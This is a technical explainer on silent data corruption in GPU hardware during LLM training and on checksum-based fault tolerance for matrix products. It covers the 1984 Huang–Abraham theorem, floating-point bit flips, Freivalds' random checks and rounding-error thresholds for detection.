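# Checksummed matrix multiplication as a defence against silent data corruption in LLM training

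## What silent data corruption is, and why matrix products are the place to look

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware returns a wrong result without any error signal, so the program continues as if the result were correct. This matters in training large language models (LLMs) because a training run occupies thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months, and a wrong number on one of them can reach all the others. Most of the arithmetic in such a run is matrix multiplication, and a program can calculate the row or column sums of a matrix product in a second way that takes much less computation than the product itself. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) calculates the sums both ways and reports a fault if they differ by more than a set threshold. Rounding nearly always causes a small difference, so the method's reliability depends on how large a difference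 the threshold allows.

### Causes, and the limits of error-correcting memory

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes a case from Facebook's data centres in which a data-processing job was losing files. The program calculated each file's size before decompressing it, and on one machine the result was sometimes zero, so the program skipped the file. The machine's logs showed no sign of a fault. Engineers eventually traced the problem to a single core of one processor, which always computed the integer part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed the integer part of 1.1⁵² as 142. Tests across hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with faults of this kind.

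Google published similar findings in the same year. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) gave the name "mercurial" to cores that occasionally miscalculate, and reported finding a few of them per several thousand machines. One such core made an encryption error that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. A check that only repeats or reverses an operation on the same hardware can therefore pass a wrong result.

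Dixit and colleagues describe causes at different stages of a chip's life, starting with manufacturing, where a badly etched transistor or a signal that arrives slightly late can flip a bit. Some weak chips pass the factory tests and fail weeks or months later. Heavily used parts of a processor degrade sooner than the rest, and eventually the whole chip wears out. Radiation is a separate cause: a particle strikes a circuit and changes a bit without doing lasting damage. Earlier research concentrated on radiation, but the faults at Facebook were repeatable, which points to defects. Evidence from GPUs also points to defects. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, a study from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, that every corruption they detected in training could be triggered again on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after days.

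A repeatable fault may still appear only some of the time, however. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, attribute most corruption in large training runs to latent defects that show only under certain conditions or after enough stress. Some of the faulty machines they studied had passed their health checks and began to fail only after use in training. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), LLM training itself stresses hardware enough to expose defects that factory screening misses. Screening before a run is therefore worth doing but is not enough on its own.

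Servers do have one well-established protection, error-correcting codes (ECC) in memory. When the memory stores a word, it also stores a few check bits that it computes from the word. On a later read it computes them again and compares. The scheme works because a stored word ought to come back unchanged. No such rule holds for an adder or a multiplier, whose output ought to differ from its inputs. If a multiplier returns 5 for 2 × 3, the memory computes check bits for the 5, and every later read confirms the 5. Dixit and colleagues note that ECC covers on-chip memory but not all the paths that data takes through a processor. Links between GPUs have error checks of their own, and Lei and colleagues suggest this as the reason why they found corruption in computation and in memory but none in communication. (ECC can fail on its own ground too: in one of their cases a stored float32 value changed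 by one bit and the protection did not react.)

### One training step as three matrix products

An LLM consists of stacked layers, and the bulk of its arithmetic sits in linear layers, each of which holds a matrix of weights W. The input to a layer is a matrix X with one row per token (a word or piece of a word) and one column per feature. One training step needs three products from each linear layer:

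- the forward product, Y = XW, which gives the layer's output;
- the input-gradient product, G_X = G_Y Wᵀ, where G_Y holds the gradient of the training loss with respect to Y, that is, how much the loss would change with each element of Y. The layer below needs G_X to continue the calculation;
- the weight-gradient product, G_W = Xᵀ G_Y, which determines how the step changes the weights.

Training code often abbreviates these to fwd, dgrad and wgrad. All three have the form C = AB, in which each element of C is a sum of k products. The number k, called the contraction length, is the size of the dimension that A and B share. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, each element of the forward and input-gradient products is a sum of 4,096 terms. The weight-gradient product sums over tokens, so each element has 8,192 terms, and more with every further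 sequence that the GPU processes at once. Rounding errors build up along these sums, so the three products are not equally easy to check.

Lei and colleagues count six matrix multiplications in the attention block of a transformer, the usual LLM architecture, and two large ones in its feed-forward block. A detector that checks these multiplications covers most of the computing time, on hardware paths that have few built-in checks. However, one of the eight faulty machines they examined closely went wrong in a normalisation step, which the detector would not cover because it is not a matrix product.

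A wrong element in one of these products spreads to other GPUs. In the simplest form of data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the weights and computes a weight gradient from its own share of the data. The GPUs then add their gradients together, and each applies the total to its copy. Suppose one GPU produces 10³⁰ where the gradient should be about 0.001. The total for that weight is then about 10³⁰ on every GPU. All the copies remain identical, so comparing them does not reveal the error, and the communication checks pass because the network delivered exactly the bits it received. A modest error spreads the same way, but nobody notices it in the total. Where a run also splits individual layers across GPUs, a wrong activation can reach other devices before any gradient is computed. The effect on the model ranges from nothing visible to a spike in the training loss.

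### Number formats, and what one flipped bit does

Computers store real numbers in floating-point formats, which divide the bits into a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. Except for very small values, the number is ±1.m × 2^(e − bias), where m is the mantissa field, e the exponent field and bias a constant of the format. The leading 1 takes up no storage, so a format with 7 mantissa bits has 8 bits of precision.

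The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error from rounding a number to the nearest representable one, and equals 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p bits of precision. Machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number, which is 2u. Papers use these names inconsistently. For instance, *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (Bayraktar, Brower and colleagues, 2026) uses "machine-precision" for 2⁻²⁴, which is the unit roundoff of float32. A threshold formula copied from one paper into another can therefore be off by a factor of two if the two quantities are confused.

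| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | Unit roundoff u | Machine epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| float16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻³ |
| FP8, E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁴ ≈ 0.063 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |

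Google's researchers devised bfloat16 for neural networks, and most LLM training uses it. It is in effect float32 without the last 16 mantissa bits. Nicholas Higham's *Half Precision Arithmetic: fp16 Versus bfloat16* (2018) explains that it has less precision than float16, about three significant decimal digits instead of four, but a much larger maximum. FP8 takes half the storage of bfloat16. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends the E4M3 variant for weights and activations and E5M2, which has more range and less precision, for gradients. FP8's range is so narrow that software usually multiplies each matrix by a scaling factor before converting it.

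How much damage a flipped bit does depends almost entirely on which bit it is. The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, and in bfloat16 its bits are 0 for the sign, 01111110 for the exponent and 1000000 for the mantissa. Flipping one bit gives:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit (1 to 0) | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.5 |
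| Lowest mantissa bit (0 to 1) | 0.75390625 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.75 in bfloat16 turns it into 2.6 × 10³⁸, which any reasonable check will catch. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit makes the number almost zero, so a sum that contains it is wrong by only about 0.75. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by about 0.004, which is only twice the error that ordinary rounding to bfloat16 can introduce on correct hardware. In float32 the same flip would change 0.75 by 6 × 10⁻⁸. Real faults need not flip exactly one bit. Lei and colleagues repeated one product on a faulty GPU and got a near-zero value in some runs and infinity in others.

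### Sums in float32, rounding at the end

Accelerators keep the running sum for each entry of a matrix product in a float32 register, the accumulator, because rounding to bfloat16 after each of 4,096 additions would make the result close to useless. The product of two bfloat16 numbers needs at most 16 bits of precision, and float32 has 24, so within the normal range the multiplications are exact and only the additions round. When the sum is complete, the hardware or the software rounds it to the output format. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) describes this as the common convention of NVIDIA's tensor cores (the matrix units in its GPUs), Google's TPU accelerators and bfloat16 training in general. Micikevicius and colleagues similarly expect a matrix product of FP8 inputs to be produced in higher precision, with any conversion done afterwards.

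The convention has gaps. NVIDIA's programming guide, quoted in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024), guarantees at least single precision for the sum when the output is float32, but only at least half precision when the accumulator and the output are both float16. The units also don't follow IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), Khattak and Mikaitis had to reconstruct the behaviour of eleven GPU models by experiment. The A100, for example, adds eight float16 products to the running sum with a single rounding, while the older V100 adds four. Two healthy GPUs of different generations can therefore return slightly different answers to the same multiplication, so a bit-for-bit comparison makes sense only between devices of the same kind.

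The final rounding matters most for a checksum. One rounding to bfloat16 can cause a relative error 65,536 times as large as one rounding to float32. For example, an accumulator value of 0.7512 is stored as 0.75. A program that adds up a row of stored outputs includes a rounding error from every element. If it can add up the accumulators before the hardware rounds them, it avoids those errors and can detect much smaller faults.

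### Early figures, and the two ways to be wrong

The first public figures on SDC in LLM training came from Meta and Google. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of all 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,000 GPUs. It attributes 6 of them (1.4%) to SDC and 148 to GPUs that failed outright. That is one SDC interruption every nine days, or roughly one per 3.5 million GPU-hours if all the GPUs ran throughout. (Lei and colleagues later counted 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, a somewhat higher rate.) *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, gives an expected rate instead of a count, stating that SDC would affect training "every week or two" at Google's scale. The Gemini team looked for SDC by replaying computations that should give identical results and by testing idle machines.

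Both figures are now dated, and both cover only the corruption that engineers noticed. Meta's table lists interruptions, so it leaves out any wrong number that never stopped the job. The engineers also classed SDC as a suspected hardware cause, not a confirmed one.

A detector can raise a false alarm on a correct product or miss a corrupted one. False alarms were common when Google trained Gemini 2.5, where the system immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that this happened for about 0.25% of steps, and that 6% of the repeats turned out to be genuine hardware corruption. In 10,000 steps, the system would therefore repeat about 25 and find a real fault in one or two. Google could tolerate the false alarms because each one required only repeating a step. A detector that halted the whole run on each alarm could not work at that rate.

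False alarms are a harder problem when checking individual matrix products, because there are so many checks. Suppose that 16,000 GPUs each check 1,000 products in every training step. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce 16 false alarms per step. Raising the detection threshold, the size of mismatch above which the detector reports a fault, removes these false alarms but also lets larger corruptions through. Misses are also harder to measure than false alarms, because repeating the product once reveals a false alarm, while a missed corruption leaves no record unless another method finds it.

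## The checksum method of 1984

People who did matrix arithmetic on desk calculators used row and column sums to catch their own mistakes. In *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, Huang and Abraham (1984) developed this into a systematic method for finding and repairing hardware errors, which they named algorithm-based fault tolerance. They designed it for arrays of many small processors that share the work of one matrix product. Existing protections for such machines included self-checking circuits, which needed 73% more hardware to detect single-bit errors, and running every processor in triplicate and taking a majority vote. Huang and Abraham instead attached sums to the matrices, because multiplying these extended matrices also produces the row and column sums of the result.

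### The checksum theorem

The column checksum matrix A_c is A with a row of column sums added at the bottom. The row checksum matrix B_r is B with a column of row sums added on the right. A full checksum matrix has both, and its corner element is the sum of all the original matrix's elements. Multiplying A_c by B_r gives C_f, the full checksum matrix of C = AB.

To prove it, let e be a column vector of ones, so that Be is the column of row sums of B and eᵀA is the row of column sums of A. With a semicolon marking the start of a new row of blocks,

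A_c B_r = [A; eᵀA] [B, Be] = [AB, ABe; eᵀAB, eᵀABe] = [C, Ce; eᵀC, eᵀCe] = C_f.

The proof uses only the identity (AB)e = A(Be). The left side sums each row of the finished product, and the right side gives the same sums without using the finished product.

Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The columns of A sum to 4 and 6, so A_c has a third row, (4, 6). The rows of B sum to 11 and 15, so B_r has rows (5, 6, 11) and (7, 8, 15). Multiplying the two gives:

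| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The hardware computed the 93 as 3 × 11 + 4 × 15. It also equals 43 + 50, as it must if the hardware is working.

Huang and Abraham proved that addition, transposition, multiplication by a constant and LU decomposition (a factoring step used to solve linear equations) also preserve the checksum property. Element-wise nonlinear functions, such as those between the layers of a neural network, do not; for example, the sum of the squares of several numbers is not generally the square of their sum. Each matrix product in a network therefore needs fresh checksums.

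A checksum is also larger than the elements it sums. Huang and Abraham considered this harmless in floating point because the exponent grows by only a few units, and they kept integer checksums modulo a power of two. They were right for float32 and bfloat16, but in float16 a row of 4,096 elements averaging 16 sums to 65,536, which exceeds the format's maximum, so the checksum needs a wider type.

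### Locating and repairing one wrong element

Suppose that a fault flips one bit of the lower left element of C. In binary 43 is 101011, and flipping the second digit gives 111011, which is 59. The program adds up the rows and columns and compares them with the checksums that came out of the multiplication:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Sum | Checksum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
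| Row 2 | 59 | 50 | 109 | 93 | 16 |
| Sum | 78 | 72 | | | |
| Checksum | 62 | 72 | | | |
| Difference | 16 | 0 | | | |

The sums of row 2 and column 1 both differ from their checksums by 16, so the wrong element is where they cross, and subtracting 16 from 59 restores the 43. If one row's sum differs from its checksum but every column of C matches, the elements of C are probably right and the error is in the checksum or the addition, so the program can replace the checksum and continue.

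Subtraction repairs an element poorly when the error is enormous. If the fault had turned 43 into 10³⁰, a float32 sum of row 2 would also be 10³⁰, because the 50 is too small to change the sum. The difference from the checksum would round to 10³⁰ too, and subtracting it would set the "repaired" element to 0. It is safer to use the checksums only to find the element and then to recompute it from row 2 of A and column 1 of B, which takes only as many multiplications as the contraction length. *A comparison of several fault-tolerance methods*, by Le Fèvre, Herault and colleagues, describes both kinds of repair.

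### Errors that cancel

Huang and Abraham define the distance between two matrices as the number of elements in which they differ, and prove that two different full checksum matrices of the same size are at least 4 apart. Changing one element of a valid full checksum matrix means its row no longer adds up, so a second element in that row must change too. The columns containing those two elements are then wrong, and each needs another change.

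This distance determines which errors the method can correct and which it can only detect. A matrix with a single error is 1 away from the correct matrix and at least 3 away from any other valid one, so there is only one sensible repair. The method always detects two errors, but it may not be able to locate them. For example, errors of 16 in the upper left and lower right corners of C change the same row and column sums, by the same amounts, as errors of 16 in the other two corners.

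Four errors can go completely undetected. For example, adding 16 to the lower left and upper right elements of C and subtracting 16 from the other two changes the rows of C to (3, 38) and (59, 34). Every element is now wrong, but the row sums are still 41 and 93 and the column sums are still 62 and 72.

Three errors are in a way worse, because the repair can corrupt a correct element. If the rows of C are (3, 22) and (59, 34), only the 22 is correct. The sums of row 1 and column 2 are both 16 too low, exactly as if the 22 were the wrong element. The program changes it to 38, and all the sums agree. A cautious implementation would recompute the element from A and B, get 22 again, and report that something else is wrong.

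Large matrices have many more such patterns. An n-by-n product has n² elements and the checksums place only 2n conditions on them, so infinitely many wrong products satisfy every condition. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example that needs no carefully balanced errors. The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), so both columns sum to 12. If the hardware swaps the columns, which can happen when it decodes a memory address wrongly, no row sum or column sum changes. The swap goes undetected only because the column sums happen to be equal. In the running example the columns sum to 62 and 72, so the column check would reveal a swap, though the row check would not.

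The row check alone is a one-sided check, and many later detectors use this form because it takes less computation. It offers much less protection, since any two errors that cancel within a row go undetected.

### Corrupted inputs

The checksums test whether C is the product of the A and B that the program summed, not whether those matrices were correct. Suppose a memory fault changes the 4 in A to a 5 before the program takes any sums. The second row of the product becomes (50, 58) instead of (43, 50). Every check on C still passes, because the program computed the column sums, 4 and 7, from the corrupted A, and the hardware multiplied that matrix correctly.

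If the program had taken the column sums of A before the fault, the column checksums would still be 62 and 72. The columns of C would sum to 69 and 80, so the column check would report a fault. The row check would still pass, because the program uses the same corrupted A to compute both A(Be) and C. A one-sided check with sums of B alone therefore does not protect A in memory, however early the program takes the sums. *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021) deliberately encodes only B, which is larger and stays in memory longer.

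An input error also does more damage than an error in the product. One wrong element of A spoils a whole row of C, and one wrong element of B spoils a whole column, so the single-element repair does not apply (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability*). Gunnels, Katz and colleagues (2000) had already extended the theory to detect errors in A and B in *Fault-Tolerant High-Performance Matrix Multiplication*, but no such extension can detect an input that was already wrong when the program first summed it. This matters in LLM training because most inputs to a matrix product are the outputs of earlier operations. An error from the normalisation fault that Lei and colleagues found on one machine would enter the next product undetected.

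### Locating an error from one side

Locating an error at the intersection of a row and a column requires both row and column checksums. Adding a second sum over the same row, with each element weighted by its position, makes it possible to locate the error from row checksums alone. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) credits this idea to Jou and Abraham, who published their more general encoding in *Fault-tolerant matrix arithmetic and signal processing on highly concurrent computing structures*. They developed it partly because the 1984 scheme could detect but not correct errors in operations such as matrix-vector multiplication.

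For a row of N elements the weights are 1, 2, …, N. If a single element in position j is wrong by δ, the plain sum is off by D1 = δ and the weighted sum by D2 = jδ. The size of the error is D1 and its position is D2/D1. (Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, subtract 1 from the ratio because they count positions from 0.)

In the example, the weighted sum of row 2 should be 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143. The program gets the same number from the inputs. The weighted row sums of B are 17 and 23, and 3 × 17 + 4 × 23 = 143. With 59 in place of 43, the plain and weighted sums are both off by 16, so the ratio is 1 and the error is in column 1. If the 50 had become 34, the differences would be −16 and −32, and the ratio of 2 would mean the error was in column 2.

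The formula assumes one error per row. Two errors of 16 in columns 1 and 3 of a longer row give D1 = 32 and D2 = 64, so the ratio D2/D1 points to column 2, whose element is correct. Subtracting 32 from that element makes both sums agree but leaves three wrong elements in the row.

Rounding makes location harder than detection. In a row of 4,096 elements, the ratio that locates the error must be accurate to within half a position, or about 0.01% near the end of the row. An error ten times the size of the rounding noise is therefore easy to detect but impossible to locate. Corruption that produces infinities or near-infinities is also a problem. *ATTNChecker* (2024), which applies the same ratio to LLM training, notes that existing checksum methods cannot handle it efficiently.

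More weighted sums can in theory correct more errors, and Le Fèvre and colleagues state that correcting k errors requires 2k + 1 checksums. In practice, numerical instability limits floating-point versions to one or two. Brent, Luk and Anfinson (1990) report in *Checksum Schemes for Fault Tolerant Systolic Computing* that earlier choices of weights ran into overflow, and they propose weights that avoid it.

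### Random check vectors

A correct product C = AB satisfies Cw = A(Bw) for any check vector w, not only the vector of ones, e. If D = C − AB is the matrix of errors, the check misses them exactly when Dw = 0. With w = e, this happens whenever the errors in each row sum to zero, and because e never changes, the check will miss the same errors every time they recur. Le Fèvre and colleagues suggest random vectors instead.

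Rūsiņš Freivalds had already analysed this kind of check in 1977 as a way to verify a matrix product faster than by recomputing it. His algorithm sets each entry of w to 0 or 1 with equal probability and compares Cw with A(Bw). In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2, and Rao (2023) gives a short proof in *Lecture 13*. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero element d in some row i and column j. Element i of Dw is d × w_j plus a sum s that depends only on the other entries of w. Whatever those entries are, element i is zero only if w_j = −s/d. Since w_j is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it takes that value with probability at most 1/2.

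Repeating the test k times with independent vectors reduces the miss probability to at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million for 20 repetitions. A single test misses the four cancelling errors above with probability exactly 1/2, the upper bound. The errors form a matrix with rows (−16, 16) and (16, −16), so the test misses them when the vector's two entries are equal, as in (0, 0) and (1, 1), and detects them with (1, 0) or (0, 1). With w = (1, 0), Cw is (3, 59) but A(Bw) is (19, 43).

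For a single wrong element, however, Freivalds' vector is worse than the vector of ones, which always includes that element in the sum. A 0/1 vector leaves it out half the time. Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with random numbers from a normal distribution, and prove that in exact arithmetic a wrong product then passes with probability zero. (They call a wrong product that passes a "false positive", which other papers call a miss.)

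The guarantee for normal random weights weakens once the comparison has to tolerate rounding, because a weight is often close to zero and shrinks the error it multiplies. If a single element is wrong by ten times the tolerance, a standard normal weight hides the error about 8% of the time, while a vector of ones never does. Random weights of +1 and −1 are a reasonable compromise, because they keep an error in a single element at full size and Freivalds' proof still applies to errors that cancel.

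### Cost, and one faulty processor at a time

Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes MKN multiply-add operations. The sums over the inputs take on the order of MK + KN operations, the figure *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) gives for a one-sided check, and adding up the finished product takes another MN. For n-by-n matrices with n = 4,096, the check adds about 5 × 10⁷ operations to the multiplication's 6.9 × 10¹⁰, or 0.07%. This proportion falls as the matrices get larger, because the multiplication grows as n³ and the check as n².

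Shi and colleagues timed an ordinary checksum scheme that locates and repairs errors, using an NVIDIA V100 GPU with M and N equal to 1,024 and K to 4,096. The scheme adds less than 1% more arithmetic, but the product took 18% to 29% longer. GPUs multiply matrices fast because they reuse each number many times after reading it from memory, and checksums don't get this benefit because a sum uses each number only once.

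Huang and Abraham append the checksums to the matrices, so one multiplication produces both the product and its checksums. Le Fèvre and colleagues compare this with residual checking, which leaves the matrices unchanged and computes Cw and A(Bw) separately. Residual checking fits existing software more easily, but appending checksums can be faster.

Huang and Abraham measured the overhead of the checksums in processors. Their basic design computes an n-by-n product on n² processors, one per element, and the checksums need 2n + 1 more. For n = 1,000, that is an increase of 0.2%.

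The method assumes that at most one processor is faulty within any short period, though that processor may return anything at all. Periodic testing has to find hidden defects before a second one appears, and memory and communication lines have their own codes. Under these conditions, one faulty processor causes one wrong element, which the method can always repair. Huang and Abraham also have the processors of the next row add up each row, so that a faulty processor never checks its own work. Such a check can miss errors, since Google's faulty core recovered the original data when it decrypted its own wrong encryption.

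A GPU does not fit this description well, because a single faulty unit can contribute to many elements of the same product, and the same chip usually does the checking. Huang and Abraham considered what happens as each processor computes more elements. Errors can go undetected when the affected elements form what they call a loop, a closed path that runs alternately along rows and columns. The smallest loop is the four corners of a rectangle. Any 2n elements of an n-by-n matrix contain a loop, so guaranteed detection requires spreading the matrix over at least n²/(2n − 1) processors, or 2,049 for n = 4,096.

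When a single processor does the whole computation, the 1984 method gives only a probabilistic guarantee. If the wrong bits are random, a full checksum matrix reveals the fault with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, or 99.99995% for n = 20. This bound relies on that randomness and does not apply to a swapped pair of columns or to an error too small for the comparison to detect.

### The tolerance

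The arithmetic so far has been exact because the numbers are small integers. Multiplying A by 7 and storing the product in bfloat16 introduces a rounding error. The lower left element should be 301, but between 256 and 512 bfloat16 can represent only even integers, so the hardware stores 300. Row 2 now sums to 650 against a checksum of 651, and column 1 sums to 433 against 434. The row and column differ from their checksums by the same amount, as they did after the bit flip, but the hardware is working correctly.

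Huang and Abraham's procedure allows "a small tolerance" for rounding errors in each comparison. They cited J. H. Wilkinson's 1963 book on rounding errors but gave no value for the tolerance. They accepted that rounding could make a healthy processor look faulty, and thought that in many cases an alarm about a large rounding error was better than an inaccurate result. They wrote that preventing such alarms would take a detailed numerical analysis, which was "beyond the scope of this paper".

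## From rounding error to a detection threshold, 1993 to 2015

Huang and Abraham left the tolerance open, and the simplest way to choose it is by trial. *A-ABFT* (Braun, Halder and Wunderlich, 2014) describes how researchers around 1990 multiplied matrices similar to the real data and raised the tolerance until the false alarms stopped. A tolerance found this way suits one matrix size and one kind of data, and Braun and colleagues thought it very likely to fail if the data changed even slightly. It is therefore a poor fit for LLM training, where the gradients change in size over a run.

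One way to set a detection threshold is to calculate how much rounding error a correct product can contain. Luk and Park did this for checksums on matrix factorisations in *An Analysis Of Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance Techniques* (1986), and Amber Roy-Chowdhury and Prithviraj Banerjee did it for matrix products in 1993.

### Rounding on the two routes to a checksum

The usual model of floating-point arithmetic is

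fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u,

where fl(…) is the computed result, op is an addition or a multiplication, and u is the unit roundoff.

A dot product of two vectors x and y of length k takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions. If the hardware adds the terms one after another, the first term goes through one multiplication and k − 1 additions, so it picks up k factors of the form (1 + d). Later terms pick up fewer. The computed result is thus the exact sum with each term multiplied by a number between (1 − u)ᵏ and (1 + u)ᵏ. As long as k·u is at most 0.01, such a number differs from 1 by at most 1.01·k·u. This gives the bound in Golub and Van Loan's textbook *Matrix Computations*:

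|fl(xᵀy) − xᵀy| ≤ 1.01·k·u·|x|ᵀ|y|,

where |x| is the vector of absolute values. The condition k·u ≤ 0.01 allows sums of about 168,000 terms in float32 but only two terms in bfloat16, which is why Ma and colleagues ruled out the resulting check for bfloat16.

A detector compares Cw with A(Bw), and rounding affects both. Let A be m-by-k, B be k-by-n and w the vector of ones. For row i, let S be the sum of |a_ip|·|b_pj| over all p and j, which is what the row sum of C would be if every term were positive. Ignoring terms in u² and the factor 1.01, rounding enters at four places:

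| Step | Largest possible error in row i |
|---|---|
| Computing the n elements of row i of C | k·u·S |
| Adding up those n elements | n·u·S |
| Adding up the rows of B to get Bw | n·u·S |
| Multiplying row i of A by Bw | k·u·S |

The errors can all push the two results apart, so the verification difference can reach 2(k + n)·u·S. Calculating S for each row takes some work, but S can't exceed ‖A‖·‖B‖, where ‖A‖ is the infinity norm, the largest sum of absolute values along any row. Omitting some small terms, a detector with the threshold 2(k + n)·u·‖A‖·‖B‖ will never raise a false alarm on hardware that rounds correctly. If w holds other weights, the threshold also needs a factor for the largest of them.

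### The k·u rule

The published rule is simpler. Smith, van de Geijn and colleagues (2015), in *Towards ABFT for BLIS GEMM*, report a fault when

largest element of |Cw − A(Bw)| > k·u·‖A‖·‖B‖,

and Ma and colleagues used the same rule on faulty machines a decade later.

The reasoning behind it appears in a 2003 paper by Turmon, Granat and colleagues, *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*. They start from a textbook bound on the rounding error of the product alone. If E is the difference between the computed C and the exact AB, then ‖E‖ ≤ k·u·‖A‖·‖B‖. The verification difference is Ew, so with a vector of ones it obeys the same bound. This treats the checksums as exact, so it counts the rounding in C but leaves out the rounding in the sums of C, in the sums of B and in the product of A with Bw. For k = n, the rule's threshold is a quarter of the one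 derived above.

In 2000, Gunnels and colleagues had used the largest of m, n and k in place of k. Like Turmon and colleagues, they use u for machine epsilon, which is twice the u in the k·u rule above.

In float32, a rule that leaves out three of the four sources of rounding rarely raises false alarms, mainly because rounding errors have random signs and mostly cancel. They add up in proportion to k only in the worst case, and Turmon and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that replaces k with its square root. Accelerators also add up long sums in pieces, which reduces the rounding further. The norms add another margin, because using them amounts to assuming that every term is positive and that the largest row of A meets the largest row of B.

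The missing terms could matter for a product with a very short contraction length and very long rows. Adding up 8,192 elements, each a sum of only 16 terms, can introduce more rounding error than computing them. Using the largest of m, n and k, as Gunnels and colleagues did, is safer in that case.

### How large an error gets through

The margin that prevents false alarms also hides faults. Suppose A and B are 4,096-by-4,096 float32 matrices with entries drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The average absolute value of an entry is 0.5, so each row of absolute values sums to about 2,048, and ‖A‖·‖B‖ is about 4.2 million. Multiplying this by k·u = 4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ gives a threshold of about 1,000. These figures are estimates calculated from the rule, not published measurements.

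Each element of C is a sum of 4,096 products with random signs, and its typical size is √4,096/3, or about 21. An error in a single element will therefore pass the check unless it is about 50 times the element's typical size. The check would miss an element that the hardware had replaced with zero, reversed in sign or multiplied by 10.

Most single bit flips would also pass the check. If the correct element is 21.33, flipping a mantissa bit changes it by at most 8, and flipping the sign changes it by 43. Flipping any one of three of the eight exponent bits makes the number smaller, and flipping a fourth multiplies it by 16, a change of 320. The check detects only flips in the other four exponent bits, which multiply the number by 256 or more, and misses flips in the remaining 28 bits.

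The result depends on the signs of the data. With entries between 0 and 1, the norms and the threshold stay the same, but nothing cancels and each element of C is about 1,000. An error then has to be about as large as the element itself to be detected, rather than 50 times larger.

In the first example, if 4,096 rounding errors add up to about √4,096 = 64 times a single error, and a row of C sums to about 64 × 21 ≈ 1,365, the verification difference from rounding is around 64 × 2⁻²⁴ × 1,365, or 0.005. The threshold is about 200,000 times larger. Gao and colleagues similarly put worst-case thresholds at ten thousand to a hundred thousand times the actual error.

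### Attempts to lower the threshold

Roy-Chowdhury and Banerjee's 1993 method, which they called simplified error analysis, sets a separate threshold for each column of C. As Braun and colleagues give the formula, the threshold for column j is

u·‖b‖₂·[(k + 2m − 2)·(‖a₁‖₂ + … + ‖a_m‖₂) + k·‖s‖₂],

where b is column j of B, a₁ to a_m are the rows of A, s is the checksum row of A, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The formula covers all four sources of rounding. The k in the first bracket accounts for computing C, the 2m − 2 for adding up the columns of C and of A, and the last term for multiplying the checksum row by b. It is "simplified" because it leaves out terms in u² and bounds whole rows and columns at once.

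It is still a worst-case bound. For the random matrices above, it gives a threshold of about 4,100, four times the k·u threshold. The method was an improvement because it needed no calibration and less computation than a full error analysis. *A new error analysis based method for tolerance computation for algorithm-based checks* (Chowdhury and Banerjee, 1996) also used error analysis to set the tolerance.

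Turmon and colleagues were preparing commercial processors for use in space, where radiation flips bits, and they tuned the threshold by experiment. They kept the norms, which reflect how rounding error grows with the size of the inputs, but replaced k with a constant. To choose it, they ran thousands of 64-by-64 multiplications in double precision (float64), flipped one random bit in half of the runs, and looked for the smallest constant that gave no false alarms.

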